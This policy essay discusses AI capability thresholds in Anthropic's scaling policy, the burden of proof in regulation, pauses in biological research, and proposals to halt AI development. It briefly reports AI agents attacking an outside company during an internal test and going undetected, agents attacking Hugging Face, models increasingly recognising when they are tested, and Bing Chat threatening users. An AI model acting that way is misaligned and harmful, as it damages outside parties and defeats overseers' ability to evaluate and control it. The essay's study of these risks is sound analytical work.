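When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied safeguards designed for models that could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes these safeguards, which included filters that blocked a narrow class of requests and more than 100 security controls to keep thieves from taking the model's weights. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, since it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy required them both for models that had reached the capability threshold and for those it had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" it.

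That clause amounts to an unquantified safety margin. It let Anthropic act without settling the difficult scientific question of which side of the line the model was on. The filters would sometimes block legitimate requests, but Anthropic could remove them if later tests showed the model was below the line. The decision seems easy to defend, since the drawbacks were small and the filters guarded against a possible catastrophe.

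The decisions of 2026 were harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the upper one if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper one.

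Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence. Participants used Mythos 5.2 to work on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

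Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's judgement but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. That is a fair complaint, because the estimated time saved nearly doubled between the two models and outsiders can't tell whether another doubling would matter. Mowshowitz also expects that somebody will eventually overcome the models' remaining failures all at once, and he is not convinced that "this methodology will catch that day in advance".

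A low overall score is reassuring only if the weakness behind it is hard to fix. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a model has a 99 per cent chance of success on nine of them but only 5 per cent on the tenth. Its chance of completing the project is about 4.6 per cent. If a new training method, or one human expert, raises the chance on the weak step to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 82 per cent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges a similar problem in its analysis of another danger, misbehaviour by the company's own models, where it lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation.

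The threshold for automated AI research is numerical but has still been hard to apply. One way to meet it is for AI progress to reach twice the fastest pace sustained without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly causing much of the increase. That would mean two years' progress in one. If better methods and more computing power together produced a ninefold gain in a normal year, they would have to produce an 81-fold gain in a year to meet the threshold. METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic is 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

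Anthropic's own statements reflect this uncertainty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, 10 November, the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Mowshowitz objects to the decision in the system card. It is sensible for a safety rule to act on expected progress, as the term gm in the margin formula does.

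### Who chooses the baseline, and who can move the line?

Any threshold that measures how much a model helps needs a baseline. Developers use human performance, a competitor's model or their own previous model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide a steady rise in risk. If each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, every release looks like a small step, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. Using a competitor's model as the baseline also means that once one company recklessly releases a dangerous model, others can use it to justify releasing equally dangerous ones.

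For its upper weapons threshold, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Because that date is fixed, small increases add up instead of disappearing into the baseline.

However, Anthropic can also change the thresholds. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains that the May version revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and its August risk report records an updated threshold for AI research too. Revisions are reasonable while people are still learning about the danger, and a rule that nobody could correct would be worse. But a company that approaches a threshold has an interest in moving it. If an outside body had to approve each change, the company could still correct its thresholds, but it would be harder to change them for its own benefit.

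Anthropic has also changed what it promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is a real problem, but separating the commitments in this way means that the strictest standards in the policy bind nobody unless competitors or governments adopt them.

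### When the evidence can't decide, the burden of proof does

The earlier test has a danger level of 150 and a standard deviation of 4. If we ignore growth, a regulator who has to prove with 95 per cent confidence that a model is dangerous before restricting it needs a score above 156.6. If the company has to prove with the same confidence that the model is safe, it needs a score below 143.4. For scores in between, the test can't prove either, so the outcome depends on who has to prove their case.

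A less accurate test widens the gap. If the test's standard deviation were 20 points, the gap would run from about 117 to 183, which might include every frontier model. A duty to prove safety could then amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for. The same would happen if a company had to rule out very rare failures using only trials without a failure. If regulators had to prove danger instead, they could hardly ever act with such a poor test.

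In some respects, companies are better placed than governments to carry the burden of proof. They have the model, the training records and the staff, so they can usually produce evidence more cheaply. A company that doesn't have to prove anything may also prefer not to look for problems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help an opponent in court. It also cites Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes.

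A standard can fall short of proof, though. Anthropic's policy recommends that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that its models won't make certain catastrophes significantly more likely. This requires less than certainty but more than an absence of bad results. How strict the standard is depends heavily on who judges the argument, and it places almost no burden on a developer that only has to convince itself. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide.

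### How much evidence should a government wait for?

Governments face the same problem before they pass any law. The International AI Safety Report calls it the evidence dilemma. Acting early may produce useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprotected.

Many people would resolve the dilemma by asking for more evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more qualified position, asking for a high standard of evidence for risks that would justify "highly committal"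 policies, which commit a government to a demanding course.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Researchers study what is easy to measure, companies choose what to disclose, and harms that have never happened leave no record. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. Nine successes alone can't rule out a failure rate of 28 per cent, but they were part of the reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

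Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

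These comparisons show that people can misuse a call for evidence, but not that this call is wrong. Tobacco and climate change come to mind because the warnings proved correct. The warnings about genetically modified crops, which Sunstein considers out of date, would suggest the opposite lesson. Undisclosed interests are a reason to read an argument more carefully, but they don't refute it.

More usefully, the reply distinguishes substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model or report an assessment of its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation,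 because these rules produce the missing evidence and a mistake mostly means extra paperwork.

This leaves less disagreement with Bommasani's group than the titles suggest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though it didn't specify what regulators should do about them. California took a similar route after the veto, passing a law in 2025 meant mainly to produce more information about AI risks. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence should justify a substantive rule, and the answer should vary with the rule. A plausible suspicion can justify a temporary filter, but forbidding a company to train a model at all needs a stronger case, unless the feared harm is so large and irreversible that even a small chance of it outweighs the drawbacks of a ban.

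People who disagree about how soon a danger will appear can still agree in advance on what would count as evidence of it. Before testing Mythos 5.2, for instance, Anthropic could have announced that a feasibility score of 5 out of 10, or work equivalent to 30 days of an expert's time, would trigger the stronger safeguards. These figures are invented, and any real thresholds would be partly arbitrary. But biologists could have disputed them before anyone knew the results, and Anthropic would have had to explain publicly any decision to ignore them.

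## What happened when research was paused for other unpredictable dangers?

Anyone who halts research because of an uncertain danger must also decide what would justify restarting it. Biology has three precedents. Scientists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, the US government stopped funding certain virus research in 2014, and since 2024 a group of scientists has tried to keep anyone from building a mirror-image bacterium.

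### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They copied this recombinant DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into these bacteria. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment in 1971 after other scientists objected.

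Berg later chaired a US National Academy of Sciences committee on the subject. In a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the committee warned that nobody could completely predict how the new molecules would behave. It asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might suffer.

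The request to pause recombinant DNA research had no legal force, and many scientists disliked it, but Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied.

Seven months later, about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume. They had very little evidence. Donald Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, later in 1975. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), he points out that the answers would eventually have to come from the forbidden experiments. In Hanemann's terms, little of the learning was independent, so a longer wait would have brought little information.

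Participants at the Asilomar conference chose to control exposure to recombinant DNA instead of trying to predict its harm. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Typical work | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
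| Low | DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or mammals | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, filtered exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The most important idea was to use weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. If they escaped, they would probably fail to establish themselves, whatever DNA they carried. Suppose that one experiment in 1,000 leads to an escape and that a weakened strain establishes itself after one escape in a million. The chance of an established leak is then one in a billion per experiment, and calculating it doesn't require knowing what the foreign DNA would do. The scientists at Asilomar expected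 such strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude, though they still had to build and test them.

The risk levels were judgements, which the statement called "difficult and intuitive at first". The group still forbade a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. On the last morning it voted on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. Only four or five people opposed the final statement as a whole, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. The evening before, a panel of lawyers had told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and predicted that the government would step in. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach an agreement.

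### Why the rules were relaxed

NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. According to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Within six months they clearly needed revising, but they hardly changed for two and a half years. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson regrets that NIH had included no procedure for changing them. Meanwhile, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. One lawsuit sought to stop all recombinant DNA work, and another sought to block an experiment that would have measured its risks. New guidelines took effect in January 1979, exempting many experiments and reducing the containment required for others.

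Some of the evidence behind this change predated the pause. *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, is poorly suited to life in the gut. Two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that it was unlikely to pass its DNA to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb it. The molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines also consulted too few experts on infection. When NIH convened such experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, they dismissed the idea that K-12 could become an epidemic germ. Part of what people learned during those years therefore came from consulting different experts, which didn't require a pause in research.

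Experience also helped, though only a little early on. By about 1978, scientists had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA investigations without any sign of harm. If each counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on the rate of harm, much too high to rule out a rare disaster. Knowing that K-12 could not thrive in the gut was better evidence, because it explained why the trials had been harmless. By 1995, the record was convincing by itself, as Berg and Singer counted millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

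The historian Susan Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, gives less credit to science. She argues that governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the controversy by pressing their interests, without resolving the technical problems. According to her account, relayed by Grist in a polemical article, the scientists who planned the NIH risk experiment avoided known pathogens partly for political reasons, and one of them remarked, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology". Some of the test animals developed tumours anyway. If that account is right, regulators should have given the experiment little weight, because its designers had chosen the conditions most likely to reassure people.

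Scientists and companies pushed to relax the rules, but the lawsuits, the bills and an activist health secretary probably delayed the change. Wright's account explains the timing better than the science does, but it doesn't show that the relaxed rules were wrong, and the later safety record suggests they weren't. The relaxation was selective. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* describes a 1981 congressional study that found the early fears largely unfounded, but work on dangerous pathogens still needed strict controls at the time.

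LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee that oversaw the guidelines, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. He considers that delay reasonable, given what anyone knew in 1975. Most of it came after the moratorium, from rules that were hard to change.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial experiments make dangerous viruses more harmful or better at spreading, to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic and help prevent one. Nobody could say how likely a laboratory accident was to cause a pandemic.

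In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It asked scientists with existing grants for this research to pause it voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue.

Published estimates of the risk differed by a factor of at least three million. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby calculated that a year of such work in one laboratory had a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done some of the disputed research, replied that an infection should spread from his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used accident records from American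 laboratories, while Fouchier assumed that his own laboratory's extra precautions greatly reduced the risk. Fouchier's figure is so small that a mistake in the calculation is far more likely than the accident, as with the smallest estimates for the Large Hadron Collider.

The government commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which wrote more than 1,000 pages. The report mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones and avoided absolute estimates of risk, because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. It helped identify worrying experiments, and in 2016 a federal advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. But officials could not use the report to determine whether a given project exceeded an acceptable yearly risk. *Dangerous Science*, a book on research policy, recommends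 using risk-benefit assessment in this more modest way, to explore risks and design safer experiments.

The pause ended in December 2017 with a new procedure, although the size of the risk was still in dispute. The health department would review a proposal before funding it if scientists could reasonably anticipate that the work would create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. Whether a proposal was reviewed therefore depended on a prediction about the experiment's result. Reviewers would ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the department for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant, which left scientists without a standard for making the prediction.

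A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that President Trump ordered a replacement one day earlier, after institutions had prepared for the change. The order also cut off federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that this second pause would last until the government had "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy".

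Officials had 120 days to write that policy, and they missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came more than 14 months after the order. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. The policy made the temporary halt permanent for the most dangerous work. It bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and adds independent reviews of other projects that may increase harm, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

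Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy judges danger by the possible consequences of the research. This can cover organisms nobody thought to list, but it is harder to check because someone has to foresee what the experiment will produce. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) also reports that some infectious disease experts said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. This is Sunstein's objection to strong precaution, and it is hard to answer with numbers without reliable estimates of either the risk of an accident or the value of the research.

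### Mirror life, a danger argued from theory

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from one form of amino acid, and its DNA from one form of sugar. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of them.

In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such a cell could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the warning as saying that people, other animals and plants could all be at risk. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes the group as saying it "cannot rule out" lethal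 infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning.

No one has observed any of this, because no mirror organism exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that building one isn't yet feasible and that some scientists think it is more than ten years away. The warning therefore rests on reasoning from known biology, and one of the weaker steps is whether a mirror cell could find enough food. Much of what ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for a mirror cell, so it might starve outside a laboratory. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* gives the scientists' reply that a mirror population might still grow on the few nutrients it could use, because it would have no natural predators, and that someone could engineer it to digest more. Nobody knows how fast it would grow, but other biologists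 can check the mechanisms behind the argument, which makes it much stronger than a general fear of new technology.

The group argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one. Researchers can gather some of the evidence safely, for example by studying how immune cells respond to individual mirror proteins. But they could not observe a whole mirror bacterium in a natural environment without taking the risk the halt is meant to prevent. The condition for ending the halt might therefore never be met, and supporters of the halt seem willing to accept that.

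Scientists can accept a pause on building mirror bacteria partly because they would give up little. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs, since they last longer in the body, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had worked towards mirror life themselves and then decided against it. They don't believe anyone is now trying to build mirror bacteria.

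The harder disagreement is over research that stops short of a living mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) points to a debate in *Nature* over where to draw the line. Drawing it at the finished organism could come too late, because the methods would already be widely available, but drawing it at the first mirror enzymes would block useful chemistry. AI regulators face the same choice when they set a safety margin. The margin for mirror life may also be shrinking. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several basic parts.

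In 2026, restraint in mirror-life research still depended mainly on scientists' promises and funders' choices. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy refused to fund work aimed at making mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for regulation. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States begin work on legislation and treaties alongside such voluntary measures, because laws and treaties take so long. They also advise against relying on countermeasures after a release.

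### What made a pause easy or hard

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | A small field of mostly academic scientists | 21 US-funded projects in 2014 | Nobody known to be building one |
| Commercial stakes | Low in 1974, high by 1980 | Low | Low for organisms, higher for mirror molecules |
| Ease of checking | Fairly easy through public grants | Easy for public grants, hard for private or foreign work | Hard for early research, which has other uses |
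| Exit condition | Better evaluation or adequate containment | A new government policy | Compelling evidence of safety |

NIH enforced its guidelines in large part through its control over research money. Scientists who ignored them could lose their grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grant funding after he used recombinant DNA techniques on two patients abroad without permission in 1980. Companies were outside this system. When Genentech and Eli Lilly wanted to manufacture products with recombinant DNA, NIH could only review the plans they chose to submit.

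The conditions for ending each pause explain much of the difference in outcome. The 1974 letter offered two, and the scientists met the second, containment, because they could design it before they understood the hazard. The 2025 funding pause would end when officials finished a document. They could do that without learning anything new about viruses, or delay it for reasons unrelated to viruses.

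### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who want to slow AI development often cite the Asilomar conference. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* presents it as a model of scientists guiding a powerful technology before it changes society. Asilomar shows that competing researchers can voluntarily stop their work before anyone has been hurt and without proof of danger. They did so across Cold War borders, since Soviet scientists took part in the meeting.

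Berg was less confident that others could repeat it. In an essay for the Nobel Prize website, he called it "problematic" whether the Asilomar model could achieve as much in current conflicts. He explained in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved in 1975 worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many scientists now work for companies. Katja Grace, who studied the conference for lessons about AI risk, also thinks commercial involvement, the size of the field and the threat of legislation may have mattered. All three are different for AI. The leading developers are companies, and a pause would stop them from improving the products they sell, while the 1974 moratorium left most molecular biologists with plenty of other experiments to do.

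Some historians and scholars of science policy doubt that Asilomar deserves its reputation, even in biology. Michigan Public (2025), reporting from the fiftieth anniversary, quotes a description of it as a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways. Berg chose the guests, and the organisers deliberately left out the ethics of genetic engineering. The group Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter arguing that scientists should not make such decisions without the public. Others have since argued that this style of governance lets experts define the problem and leaves governments to catch up. AI companies that write their own safety thresholds are open to the same criticism.

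Biologists could breed bacteria that die outside the laboratory, so they could learn from experiments while limiting the harm from a mistake. AI developers have no equally dependable way to build such a weakness into a model while keeping it highly capable, and a stolen copy of its weights works as well as the original. Asilomar is also an overly favorable precedent because the feared hazard turned out to be small. The gain-of-function pause resembles the AI debate more closely because informed experts disagreed about the risk by a factor of millions, three years of study did not resolve the disagreement, and officials still had to choose a policy.

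## Should AI development stop until its results can be predicted?

Some researchers and politicians want companies to stop building more capable AI until somebody can predict what it will do. Critics reply that nobody will learn to predict such systems without building them, in which case a halt would only postpone the danger. But if researchers can learn to predict them without building them, continued development could cause a catastrophe that a few years of research would have prevented.

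### The argument in four steps

1. Some future AI system could do enormous harm that nobody could reverse.
2. No present method can reliably show in advance which system that will be.
3. Training such a system, or using it inside the company that made it, may already be dangerous, so a test before release could come too late.
4. Developers should therefore not train more capable systems until a reliable method exists.

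Few people in this debate reject the first step outright, though they disagree widely about how likely the harm is. Even Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, who opposes a pause, accepts a version of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but people could recover from it. The evidence for irreversible harm, such as human extinction, is still mainly theory and expert opinion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely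 bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

The second step has the best evidence. Companies can forecast pretraining loss accurately but often fail to forecast particular abilities, and testers discovered the July 2026 attacks by accident. Westover (2026) goes further, arguing in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Still, a model trained with the same methods as its predecessor and slightly more compute will usually resemble it. The second step is about the exceptions, and a single exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

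The third step looks more plausible since July, when OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during an internal test. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Thieves can also steal a model that a company never releases. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires far more intrusive measures. The models in the July incident had already gone through training, but models can also run programs and use tools during reinforcement learning, so the same thing could happen before training ends.

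Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a halt would do more good than harm. That depends on what researchers would learn and what everyone else would do during the halt.

### What five proposals would stop

The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories and independent experts would write shared rules during the pause to make future systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody could have known that six months would be enough to meet such a demanding standard.

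Later that year the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed limits with no end date. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) would cap both the compute used to train a model and the speed at which it runs. He suggested that about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 needed, might mark the boundary between systems that compete with people and systems that surpass them. Humanity could build stronger systems later if it judged them safe, preferably with a proof of safety.

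The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls on governments to prohibit the development only of AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support for building such systems and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The signatories include the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) and five Nobel laureates (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

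A month later, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice, led by the United States and China. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models.

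The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would gradually make its limit on compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model trained at the treaty's limit would match one trained today with a hundred times as much compute. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of progress at that rate.

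In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules. Advanced systems would then need approval before deployment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in Congress.

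| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passage of at least six months, with new safety rules |
| Aguirre's limits, November 2023 | Training above about 10²⁵ FLOP, and running models above a set speed | A judgement that stronger systems are safe |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
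| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research leading towards superintelligence | Years of success in alignment research, agreement that its methods work, and controls on misuse |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Advanced development temporarily, superintelligence permanently | For the temporary pause, an agency with rules and review procedures |

The bill's definition of superintelligence may be hard to apply. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system could meet this standard without matching humans at every task, so a strict agency might conclude that companies already sell such systems. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. To enforce that part, the agency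 would have to make the kind of prediction that, according to the second step of the argument, nobody can make.

### Can researchers learn to predict systems that do not exist?

Amodei thinks extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study those dangers would have taught developers little, so he says a pause "made little sense". He calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and spent it on alignment research, they could greatly reduce the danger. He wants to pace development, which he distinguishes from halting training.

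Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a different judgement in 2023. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re Not Ready*, wrote that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models of the day. If everyone had shared his views, he would have supported a worldwide pause. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

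Waiting until models are worth studying could justify continuing every year, because next year's models will probably always be more informative than this year's. If today's models are an almost endless source of insight, researchers don't need stronger ones yet. Amodei's argument about what models can teach therefore does little to explain why he prefers slowing down to stopping. He gives other reasons in his second essay.

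Researchers could do much of the missing work during a halt because it does not require larger training runs. They could test a forecasting method by using it to predict a newer model's known results from the records of older models. They could train many small models to find out why some abilities appear abruptly. They could also study why a model recognises a test and how much its best score rises with better tools.

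But the last of these experiments could make AI more capable. A method that gets better answers from a model in a safety test may also get better answers for customers or criminals. A very strict halt would forbid some of the research its supporters want, while a looser one would let companies continue developing AI by calling it safety work. Westover wants companies to do safety work that doesn't improve capabilities "too much", so someone would have to set that limit.

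Other knowledge seems to require more capable systems. Researchers with only the models of early 2023 could hardly have observed 1,200 agents organising themselves. Similarly, Claude Mythos 5 showed much less evaluation awareness than its successors. If development had stopped at Mythos 5, researchers would have had little of this behaviour to study. They would also have had less reason to worry about it until the halt ended and a company trained the next model, which is when they would have needed to predict it.

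Opponents of a pause also point to the history of alignment research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general-purpose model to work on. They mostly developed theories and ran small experiments, and critics say much of this work has been of little use for understanding modern systems. This is evidence that theories can lose touch with reality when nobody can test them. It is weaker evidence against a halt now, because researchers would keep the models of 2026 and could test their theories on them.

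A more ambitious hope is that AI will do the research. A slightly more capable model might solve in months what would take people decades, so stopping just before building it would waste time. Scher and colleagues doubt that early models of this kind could solve the hardest problems quickly. More capable models would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the models' work or find a way to get useful results without that trust. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks automated alignment research would help a great deal. But Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, adds that even automated researchers need enough time to finish one stage before the next begins.

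Those who want a full stop also object to continuing until models are as useful as possible and then stopping. That plan works only if developers know how close they are to the danger, can stop quickly enough, and still have the power to stop. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. The less certain developers are about where the danger begins, the earlier they have to stop.

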